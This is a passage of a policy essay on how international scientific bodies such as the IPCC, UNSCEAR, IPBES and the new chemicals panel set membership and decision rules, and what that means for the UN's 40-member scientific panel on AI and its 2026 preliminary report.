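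The dispute over dates also held up the budget. At a three-day online meeting in early December 2026, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. Without it, the secretariat could not have paid for meetings of authors or governments, even with money it already had. The IPCC said in a press release that all its planned work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the release "misleading" and said the work would go on only "under very difficult conditions".

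More than 30 African governments had warned the secretariat that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make an online session hard to join. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, said fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. The studies from the pandemic found that online sessions raised attendance overall. This meeting may have been unusual, but attendance can also fall in one region while rising overall.

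The United States has left the panel in practice. President Donald Trump set out the decision in a memorandum on 7 January 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit. The IPCC responded the next day that participation is voluntary and open to all UN members, "with or without a formal announcement". The United States can therefore stop attending and later return without having to resign or reapply. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) reported that it was absent from the March 2026 session in Bangkok and that the panel faced a budget shortfall. American scientists can still be authors, because the rules allow observer organisations to nominate people and the panel to invite experts in their own right.

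### The climate panel as a model for AI

Many proposals for an international scientific body on AI are modeled on the IPCC, but three of its features would work poorly for AI.

The IPCC works slowly. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts the IPCC's assessment cycles at six to seven years. Special reports can be quicker, but the one on 1.5 °C still took 34 months from the Paris invitation to approval. If the governments at Bletchley Park had asked for an AI report on that timetable in November 2023, it would have come out in September 2026. Bengio has found even an annual AI Safety Report too slow.

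Some of that time goes to careful review, as Oweke points out, and an AI body that works faster will probably catch fewer errors. The current deadlock is a separate problem. Since 2017, the IPCC has considered shortening its cycle to five years to match the stocktake, or lengthening it to ten years with updates in between, but governments have agreed on neither. An AI panel could avoid such a deadlock if its founders set the publication dates at the start instead of leaving each one to negotiation.

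Line-by-line approval would also let the governments with the most to lose remove awkward findings. In climate talks these have often been oil producers and large emitters. In AI they would probably be the countries where the leading developers are based, which have an interest in how a summary describes their companies' products. Authors may also soften a text before anyone objects. De Pryck reports that climate authors look for governments' "red lines" while drafting, and that this can lead to self-censorship. But approval would also give Kenya or Barbados more power over the wording than any government has over the AI Safety Report, though how much they gained would depend on whether they could afford to send enough people to use it.

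The evidence is the hardest feature of the climate panel to reproduce for AI. Climate authors can resist a minister because they base their sentences on published research that anyone can look up. Universities and public agencies collect most of the measurements, and many countries run their own climate models. The companies that build frontier AI own much of the best evidence about it, including internal test results, misuse records and training details. Oweke adds that industry pays for much of AI research and that this tilts the research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society.

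The IPCC's rules allow authors to use unpublished material if they justify it and reviewers can get a copy. An AI panel could adopt the same rule. But a company could refuse to share its test results, and the authors would then have nothing to cite when a government asked them to remove a sentence.

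## Radiation, biodiversity and chemicals: three other rules for membership

Any UN member can join the climate panel, but the governments with the most staff have most of the influence. Three other scientific bodies have different rules. The UN General Assembly decides which states sit on its radiation committee. The biodiversity platform is open to every country, but its expert panel has an equal number of seats for each UN regional group. The newest body, on chemicals and pollution, also combines open membership with regional seats. Eighteen months after founding it, governments still have not agreed on how to run its meetings.

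### Radiation: a closed list

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Fallout reached nearby inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm about such tests led the UN General Assembly to set up the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in December 1955. The Assembly named 15 member states and asked each to send one scientist, with advisers. A state not on the list could join only if the Assembly voted to enlarge the committee, which it has done four times.

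| Year | Members | States added |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 15 | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Soviet Union, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| 1973 | 20 | Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan, West Germany |
| 1986 | 21 | China |
| 2011 | 27 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine |
| 2021 | 31 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

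The Assembly has never applied one fixed set of criteria. The original list included all three states that then had nuclear weapons. The five states added in 1973 came from five different regional groups, evidently for geographical balance. China, added in 1986, had tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1980.

The six states that joined in 2011 waited about four years. After they told the Assembly that they wanted to join, it invited each of them in 2007 to send a scientist as an observer, and asked the Secretary-General what a larger committee would cost. In 2009 it asked the committee to develop objective criteria that would apply equally to current and future members. It then admitted all six together, so the criteria do not seem to have excluded anyone who had applied. The next four states also started as observers. They attended the committee's 2018 session alongside 27 member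 states and more than 150 scientists, according to a United Nations summary of the chair's remarks, and the Assembly made them full members in 2021.

In practice, a state could join by asking publicly, sending a qualified scientist for several years, and waiting for the Assembly to accept the cost. This is manageable for Norway or South Korea but much harder for a country with no radiation institute.

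The closed list has left out some of the countries that radiation harmed most. Belarus and Ukraine, which were severely contaminated by the Chernobyl accident of 1986, got their own seats 20 years after they became independent. France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian desert in the 1960s, but Algeria did not join until 2021. The Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices, have been in the UN since 1991 but have never had a seat. The main exception is Japan, which has been a member from the start.

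On the other hand, the committee has produced findings that its most powerful members cannot have liked. Its first report, in 1958, listed an end to contamination from nuclear weapons tests among the steps that would benefit human health, although the three countries then testing such weapons were all members. Regulators around the world, including in countries that have never had a seat, base their radiation limits partly on its estimates. But after the Fukushima accident of 2011, groups of doctors accused it of underestimating the harm to health. Whether or not they were right about the doses, that accusation is easier to make against a committee whose members mostly have nuclear industries.

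### Biodiversity: five seats per region

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012 to assess research on nature and its decline. Any UN member can join, and about 150 have. Member governments meet in a plenary to decide what to assess and to approve the summaries line by line, as governments do in the climate panel.

A Multidisciplinary Expert Panel oversees the science at IPBES. Parmenter, of the British waste managers' institution CIWM, discussed IPBES as a model for the chemicals panel and explained that its expert panel has 25 scientists, five from each of the five UN regions. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's call for candidates, *IPBES is looking for new members of its Multidisciplinary Experts Panel* (2021), member governments propose people, the regions nominate from among them, and the plenary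 elects the panel. The members serve as individual experts and do not speak for their governments.

The IPBES panel defines the scope and methods of assessments and selects the experts who carry them out, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Scientific Excellence Sought in Nominations for IPBES Multidisciplinary Expert Panel* (2025). One chair appoints the writers of the International AI Safety Report, while IPBES gives that role to a group with as many members from Africa as from Western Europe and North America.

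Giving each region the same number of seats leaves countries unequally represented, because the regional groups differ in size. The table compares the expert panel with the radiation committee.

| UN regional group | UN members | Radiation committee members | Biodiversity panel seats | UN members per biodiversity seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
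| Eastern Europe | 23 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 193 | 31 | 25 | 8 |

The regional quota gives Africa a fifth of the seats instead of a tenth. But it gives Eastern Europe more than twice as many seats per country as Africa or Asia-Pacific. It also reserves no seats for small or poor states within a region, so China, India, Japan and the Pacific islands compete for the same five Asia-Pacific seats.

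### Equal seats, unequal authorship

Equal seats on the expert panel have not produced equal authorship. For its first work programme, from 2014 to 2018, IPBES received over 2,000 nominations from governments and other organisations and chose more than 1,000 experts for 17 groups. Researchers analysing these nominations and selections found that the mix of regions, genders and disciplines was still unbalanced. Other researchers found that the first eight assessments relied disproportionately on English-language literature and on authors from English-speaking countries.

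The selection procedure explains part of this. The expert panel can choose only from nominees, and no more than a fifth of those it selects may be nominated by organisations rather than governments. If a region's governments nominate few specialists, even a fair-minded panel will select few authors from there. Authors also work unpaid, often for about three years, which is easier at a well-funded university. IPBES does pay for travel by experts from developing countries.

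Language bias is harder to fix through membership rules. An ecologist from Senegal or Peru who joins an author team will usually draft in English and cite journals that the other authors can read. A team with the right mix of nationalities may therefore still miss research published in French, Spanish or Chinese. An AI assessment could easily have the same problem, since much AI model testing is also in English.

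Regional quotas also cover only the people whom governments put forward, which leaves out communities that no government represents well. In 2017, IPBES therefore adopted separate procedures for indigenous and local knowledge, which a task force oversees. Authors meet indigenous peoples and local communities in workshops when planning an assessment and again when they have drafts to discuss. Communities can also submit material through open calls, and authors are supposed to get a community's free, prior and informed consent before using its knowledge.

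Some evidence suggests that the climate panel suffers from having less provision for Indigenous knowledge than IPBES. IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments* (2026) draws on interviews with nine IPCC and IPBES authors who have worked with Indigenous knowledge. It concludes that this knowledge remains marginal in climate assessments despite some progress, and it recommends funding for participation and new institutional structures. Nine interviews are too few to measure how much difference the IPBES procedures make, but IPBES already has much of what the paper recommends.

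### Chemicals: the founding bargain

The UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members discuss environmental policy, called for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in March 2022. Negotiations ran past their deadline of the end of 2024, and governments founded the panel on 20 June 2025 in Punta del Este, Uruguay. The panel is meant to assess evidence, spot new dangers early and help countries build their own expertise.

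Negotiators chose to give membership to states that ask for it rather than to every state automatically. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025), any UN member state can join by stating that it wants to, and so can the two non-member observer states, the Vatican and Palestine. One delegate briefly tried to reopen debate on the reference to observer states. Another then asked to add "people under occupation" to a list of possible observers, and the first delegate backed down.

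The European Union wanted to become a member but did not. As an observer, it can speak, reply and make proposals, but it cannot vote. The panel can replace this temporary arrangement only by consensus, so a single member could keep the EU out indefinitely.

In the argument over decision rules, some governments wanted a vote as a last resort on matters of substance, so that nobody could use consensus as a veto, a risk that later proved real. Others replied that voting on scientific questions would damage the panel's legitimacy. The second group won, so the panel decides matters of substance by consensus, while members can vote on procedure.

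Governments agreed that an Interdisciplinary Expert Committee, which resembles the biodiversity panel, would do the scientific work. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), by two chemists who attended the talks for Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry, explains that governments will nominate the committee's members and the plenary will elect them. Each UN region will have the same number of seats. The negotiators did not settle what that number will be or when scientists from outside government may observe the committee's meetings.

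Developing countries had opened the Uruguay meeting by asking for equal representation of developed and developing countries on this committee and for decisions by consensus. They got consensus and an equal number of seats for each region, so by the test of influence used here they may well have shaped the rules. Russia also welcomed both outcomes, so some of the credit belongs to larger countries. Small states also held posts in the talks. Keima Gardiner of Trinidad and Tobago co-chaired one of the three main negotiating groups, and Antigua and Barbuda sat on the committee that steered the process.

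### Conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest matter more for chemicals than for biodiversity, because manufacturers have a large financial stake in the panel's findings and employ many of the scientists who know the products best. A conflict-of-interest policy normally requires experts to declare their employers, funding and investments, and specifies who decides whether a connection is serious enough to exclude someone.

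In November 2023, the UN Environment Programme circulated its *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023) as a text for negotiators to work from. They did not finish it in Uruguay, and sent it to the panel's first plenary with some passages still in brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed. South Africa asked for a policy that would prevent "harmful influence". Before the plenary, IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, pointed out that the policy had already been negotiated extensively.

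The two chemists report that some governments expect lobbying from both industry and campaign groups. Excluding both would be the simplest protection, but it would also exclude expertise that governments may need. Companies sell about 350,000 chemicals, and regulators have hardly any safety data on most of them. A small environment ministry may depend on outside specialists to interpret the data that exist. A panel on AI has the same difficulty, since many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

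Money can also bias a panel's work. Some developing countries feared that rich donors would pay only for topics that interested the donors. Governments agreed in Uruguay that donors cannot tie contributions to specific activities unless the plenary allows it.

### The first plenary

The panel's first plenary met in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026. More than 700 people came, including delegates from 127 member states. The United States joined during the session, a month after President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the climate panel. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026), the meeting ended without an agenda, a trust fund, a site for the secretariat or a date for the next session.

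The trouble began with a dispute over Eastern Europe's two seats on the Bureau, the ten-member group that steers the panel between plenaries. Each region has two seats. The other four regions agreed on their candidates, and the plenary elected them without a vote. Eastern Europe had four candidates: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Czechia, Russia and Ukraine. Under the Environment Assembly's rules, the plenary could have voted to choose between them. Russia opposed any vote that its candidate might lose, so it wanted the panel to adopt its own rules first.

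Colombia proposed borrowing the Environment Assembly's rules for that one session. Many members supported the idea because it would have let them set up the trust fund and plan further work. Saudi Arabia opposed it on behalf of the Asia-Pacific group, and Russia, Brazil, Argentina and Mauritius, among others, agreed. They argued that a new panel should have its own rules before it did anything else. Their position is defensible in principle, but it meant that any country able to delay the rules could hold up all the panel's other work.

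Regional blocs also made it harder to see what small states wanted. The Asia-Pacific group includes Japan and most of the Pacific island countries, which had little obvious reason to delay a panel on pollution. A small delegation gains speaking time and influence by working through its region, but it may have to accept a position shaped by a larger neighbour.

The table shows what governments had settled in Uruguay and what had changed by the end of the Geneva session.

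| Issue | Agreement in June 2025 | Position after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any UN member or observer state that asks | In use |
| European Union | Observer with extra rights, for now | No permanent status |
| Decisions on substance | By consensus | Unchanged |
| Decisions on procedure | By vote | Unchanged, but no vote held |
| Bureau | Two places per region | Eight of ten filled |
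| Expert committee | Equal seats for five regions | Number of seats not set |
| Conflicts of interest | Unfinished draft | Still a draft |
| Secretariat | One location, run by the UN Environment Programme | No choice between Geneva and Nairobi |

Sources differ on how many rules were agreed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 12 of 50, while the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026) reported provisional agreement on 21 of 52. On either count, more than half were still open. According to the Council's report, most countries shared the EU's goal of getting the panel working, but "a small group of countries" refused to move on anything else before the rules were finished. The EU was a party to the dispute, but the Bulletin's account broadly matches the Council's.

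Some of the remaining disagreements were about how open the panel should be, including whether expert bodies could meet in private and whether people could take part online. One suggestion was to require two-thirds of the members to agree before an observer could speak.

The panel's chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, held an informal meeting on the rules in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026. Only members and the EU could attend, with up to two experts each, according to the United Nations registration page. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* reports that 145 people from 90 members and the EU attended. The chair planned to explain the results online on 14 December. Governments have yet to resume the first plenary. One observer in Geneva thought the panel could "very ambitiously" publish its first assessments in 2030.

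### What each rule protects and costs

A closed list protects expertise and continuity. Every member of the radiation committee has a reason to send a specialist, and the group is small enough to discuss technical detail. But a state outside the list depends on the members to study the harms it suffers. For AI, a list based on existing expertise would probably favour the same countries that Britain invited to Bletchley Park.

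Regional quotas protect balance when authors are chosen, and they safeguard Africa's place much better than one host's list does. But they cannot produce trained nominees, paid research time or literature in more languages. They can also move a political conflict into a region, as happened in the Eastern European dispute. A quota needs a way to choose between rival candidates when the region cannot agree, and the chemicals panel did not have one.

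Open membership protects a panel's legitimacy, because a government that could have joined has less reason to dismiss the findings as someone else's. It tends to slow decisions, but it doesn't fully explain the deadlock over chemicals. The biodiversity platform is open to the same countries and also decides substantive matters by consensus, yet it has published a long series of assessments. The chemicals panel began work without agreed rules while Russia and Ukraine were competing for the same seats. Its founders could have avoided some of the delay by adopting temporary rules on the day they created it.

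A body can also use different rules for governments and for scientists. Every state can have a say in choosing the members of an expert group without having a seat on it. The General Assembly did this for its AI panel and also limited how many experts may share a nationality.

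## The UN scientific panel on AI: forty experts appointed by the General Assembly

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and left its design to later talks. Supporters often called the idea an "IPCC for AI", but that left much of the design open, because the climate panel combines independent authors with governments that approve every line of the summary. From January to August 2025, governments argued over how much of that government role to copy. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks as co-facilitators and published the later drafts, so outsiders can compare versions, which Britain never allowed for the Bletchley Declaration.

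### Competing designs for the panel

The Group of 77 (G77), the UN's main negotiating bloc of developing countries, wanted governments to have the largest role. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq delivered in February, the bloc asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC". Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect the panel's officers, and independent scientists would staff the working groups.

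At the end of February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) described a different body, made up of independent experts, with a selection committee to oversee open nominations. In a statement on 14 March, the G77 said it "strongly rejects" the committee and called for "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility".

Five days later the co-facilitators circulated a zero draft, the first full text for governments to negotiate. It proposed that the Secretary-General appoint 20 experts to run the panel and that the General Assembly elect 40 advisers to help them, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil society project.

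*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a submission from Oxford University, suggested replacing the 40 advisers with 40 governments. Scientists with no current ties to government or industry would draft the annual report, and the council of governments would approve it. The council could change the scientists' wording only if two-thirds of its members, or 27 of the 40, agreed. A single government could add a footnote recording its dissent, but blocking the report would take 14.

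The Oxford design protects the text well, but it would have left 153 UN members without a seat on the council, and it recommended a norm of always including the leading AI countries. It also suggested that Britain's AI safety institute help lead the working group on risks, partly so that governments could later merge the UN's report with the International AI Safety Report.

Negotiators moved closer to the G77's position in May. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the first revision of the draft resolution would have created a "Plenary on AI", a body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work.

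| Design | Who would choose the experts | What governments could do with the report |
|---|---|---|
| G77, February–March 2025 | Criteria-based selection, under officers elected by states | Sit in a plenary like the IPCC's |
| Elements paper, February | A selection committee | No stated role |
| Zero draft, March | The Secretary-General | No stated role, though 40 elected advisers would contribute as individuals |
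| Oxford proposal, April | The Secretary-General, with the approval of 40 states | Amend it, add dissents and approve it |
| First revision, May | A committee of 20, half of them elected by the Plenary on AI | Discuss the panel's work twice a year and give input |
| Resolution 79/325, August | The Secretary-General, with appointment by the General Assembly | Hear updates and comment |

### Why governments disagreed about their own role

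Oweke, who represented the G77 in UN negotiations on AI, writes that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

The developing countries' main argument was about legitimacy. Oweke writes that governments accept a scientific body more readily if it responds to their priorities and takes account of their circumstances. The bloc also wanted the panel to commission studies on gaps in knowledge that affect developing countries, and to run fellowships or training programmes. A panel with no link to governments could ignore both requests. Choosing members on scientific merit alone would also tend to favour countries that already have many AI researchers.

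The European Union told the General Assembly that it had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. There is good reason for this concern, since governments have kept true but awkward findings out of climate summaries. Some states wanted more control than the G77's official position implied. Iran said that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger*.

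Richer countries probably gave up less influence by keeping governments out. Many of them have their own AI safety institutes, and their universities employ most of the people who wrote the AI Safety Report. A government without either has few other ways to influence what scientists study.

Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. They also wanted UN agencies to provide only administrative help, because the agencies compete for money and mandates in digital policy.

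### One paragraph, four versions

The second revision, of 4 June 2025, removed the Plenary on AI and the appointment committee. The Secretary-General would now recommend 40 experts, and the General Assembly would appoint them. The United Nations' *Letter from the co-facilitators* (2025) says the two ambassadors used edits from member states and their own "bridging proposals".

Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the G77 and China could not support the draft. The organisation, which works on human rights in digital policy, had the opposite complaint, that the appointment process had become too dependent on states.

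The paragraph on choosing members then changed three times.

| Version | Nominations by governments | Developing countries | Limit on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | "due consideration to nominations submitted by Member States and other nominations" | Not mentioned in this paragraph | None |
| Third revision | Same wording | Not mentioned in this paragraph | Two "of the same nationality" |
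| Fourth revision, 17 July | Removed | "varying levels of technological development, including from developing countries" | Two "of the same affiliation" |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | "due consideration to nominations from Member States" | Same as the fourth revision | Two "of the same nationality or affiliation" |

A cap on nationality limits how many panel members can come from the United States or China, and a cap on affiliation does the same for any single company or university. The UN General Assembly's fourth revision would have allowed any number of Americans, as long as no more than two had the same employer.

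*Letter from the co-facilitators* (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025) placed that revision under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a government objects before a deadline. The letter is dated 17 July, and the deadline was 1 p.m. the next day, which gave small missions little time to consult their capitals. At least one government evidently objected, because the General Assembly adopted a different text in August. The final version restored government nominations and removed the mention of nominations from anyone else.

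This negotiation is the best available test of whether smaller countries influenced a rule about AI. The clause on nominations is evidence that they did, since the G77 had asked for a role in nominating experts before the clause returned to the draft. The G77 again listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities in its statement at the adoption. But the drafts don't show who proposed each edit, so another group of states may have asked for the same thing.

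The funding clause matches the bloc's request more closely. On 14 March the bloc asked for information about the panel's funding to be available "in full transparency". The UN General Assembly's second revision mentioned only voluntary contributions, but the third required them to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". It also expanded "capacity gaps" into a passage on computing and skills in developing countries, and added a paragraph on how UN agencies should help. These additions came after the G77 had withheld its support from a draft with much less detailed language.

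The evidence is weaker that the bloc influenced the rule requiring one of the two co-chairs to come from a developing country. The bloc had asked for fair representation "at all levels", but a version of the rule was already in the zero draft. The UN often pairs a developed country with a developing one, as it did with the co-facilitators, Spain and Costa Rica, so they may have included the rule without prompting.

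The G77 also lost on several points. It did not get a plenary, officers elected by states, or any way to change the panel's findings. It had also wanted a clear outcome from the UN's yearly Dialogue. The fourth revision provided for governments to negotiate a declaration, but the final resolution provides only for consultations to agree on "common understandings". Governments may have traded the negotiated declaration for the clause on nominations, because both changes came in the last six weeks, but this is a guess.

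Small states did not win these gains alone. Oweke puts the bloc at 134 countries, including India and Brazil, and China spoke alongside them. Still, Kenya represented the group throughout the eight months of talks, and Costa Rica helped draft the text. A demand from Kenya is much harder to ignore when 133 other countries and China support it.

### From 2,600 candidates to 40

UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited applications from anyone who met published criteria. The position is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, and this probably favours people whose universities or companies allow them time for it. Three UN bodies (ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) reviewed the candidates, according to Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* (2026). More than 2,600 people applied,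 and about one in 65 got a place.

Guterres announced the list on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly usually approves such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

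The American representative called the panel and the UN Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She cited national sovereignty and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technology. The objection about regulation seems misplaced, because the panel cannot regulate. The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months earlier.

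Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not withhold support from one expert without withholding it from the other 39. The UN's account of the meeting includes no reasons for Paraguay's and Tunisia's votes.

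Speaking for the G77, Uruguay supported the list and regretted the vote. The British representative asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Who the members are

The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most that the resolution allows.

| UN regional group | UN members | Panel members | UN members per seat | Countries |
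|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 7 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 5 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 8 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 8 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
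| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 2 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
| Total | 193 | 40 | 5 | |

If the panel had followed the biodiversity platform's rule of equal seats, each region would have eight members. Africa has eight. The Western group has almost twice as many, and most of its extra seats would have gone to Eastern Europe and to Latin America and the Caribbean under that rule. But the panel is much more balanced than the writing team of the AI Safety Report, which had nobody from an institution in Africa or Latin America. Seven of the eight African members also come from countries that were not at Bletchley Park.

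The panel includes Alvitta Ottley from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, and Awa Bousso Dramé from Cabo Verde, which has about half a million. Latvia and Singapore also have nationals on the panel, but the Pacific islands have none.

Some panel members work outside their home countries. Ottley works at Washington University in St. Louis, and Rita Orji of Nigeria works at Dalhousie University in Canada. Researchers like them may know both the leading laboratories and the needs of their home countries. However, appointing them does less to build expertise in those countries than appointing researchers who work there. It also doesn't give their governments a seat, because all members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

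The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the UN Dialogue opened in Geneva. Between its first meeting and the report, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027.

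The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven areas: the technology itself, its uses in science and public services, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and governance. Many of the risks it describes are already causing harm, including sexual images of children, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, and fake recordings of politicians. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks could lead to "catastrophic outcomes".

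The panel writes about concentrated power more directly than the summit declarations do. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Companies made 91% of them. Single suppliers also hold at least 80% of the market at several stages of chip production. Most countries therefore depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". The panel also mentions the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", a danger for any government that runs public services on foreign machines. It is less careful with the claim that 118 countries take no part in major AI governance discussions, which it repeats without giving the limits of that count.

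The panel also has specific information for smaller countries about language. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment.

The members' own research influenced what the panel wrote. The panel cites work on African languages by Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates, and work by Anna Korhonen of Finland on languages in which AI works badly. A box on why fluent text can be false adapts an article co-written by Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany. The choice of members therefore affects the panel's work as well as its image. But the panel did not say who wrote each chapter, so readers can't tell what most of the members from smaller countries contributed.

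As its mandate requires, the panel gives no list of recommendations, though some of its wording comes close. It writes that AI agents represent a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option", but it does not say which measure governments should fund first.

The panel reports disputes in published research better than disputes among its own members. It gives economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, environmental costs and the use of AI to make biological weapons. But it says only that the text represents a "broad consensus" among its members and that nobody is expected to endorse every point,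 without identifying the points in dispute. In 2024, by contrast, an Irish nominee could print his objections to Bengio's interim report under his own name.

### The two assessments compared

The UN panel took up several subjects that the AI Safety Report had dropped five months earlier.

| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | General-purpose AI | Mainly general-purpose AI, with some task-specific systems |
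| Benefits | Outside its focus on risks | A chapter on science, health, education and farming |
| Cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, jobs | Covered | Covered |
| Biological and chemical risks | A section | Mainly listed as a gap in the evidence |
| Bias, privacy, environment | Left out of the narrower scope | Covered |
| Gaps between rich and poor countries | No section | A central finding |
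| Who writes | 33 writers and a chair | 40 appointed members |
| Governments' part in the text | Nominees comment on drafts | No formal review |

Neither report has a section on copyright. The UN panel also leaves out military AI, because the General Assembly limited its mandate to civilian uses. This is a serious omission for countries more likely to face AI weapons than to build them.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the 2026 Safety Report for some of its main arguments. One is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on limited evidence or wait until it may be too late. Another is that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

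But the other 39 members can disagree with him, and the UN document's long passages on children, human rights and language suggest that the panel does not simply follow his agenda.

### Critics of the panel's independence

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent of companies or states. They objected that it had not explained how it chose its topics, weighed evidence or settled disagreements, but they did not accuse any member of bias. In February, Britain had asked the panel to publish much the same procedures. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

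The criticism of members' personal interests is convincing. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and members to keep disclosing them, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency has a public database of such declarations. The panel could set up a similar one.

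They also object to the funding. The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation with money from the technology industry. This is awkward for a body that warns about concentrated power. The member states are largely responsible, because they told the UN to support the panel from existing resources and voluntary gifts. The secretariat named the donors in the report but did not give the amounts, which falls short of the "full transparency" the G77 asked for.

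The panel can better defend its independence from governments. States can nominate candidates, appoint the members and, up to twice a year, question the co-chairs. The General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, opened one of these question sessions, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments can't use these powers to change the panel's text, and the panel states that it had full discretion over the contents.

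The panel's independence from the UN is less clear. Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office, but that office now coordinates it and had earlier helped review candidates for the panel. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which is meant to limit the office's influence. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation.

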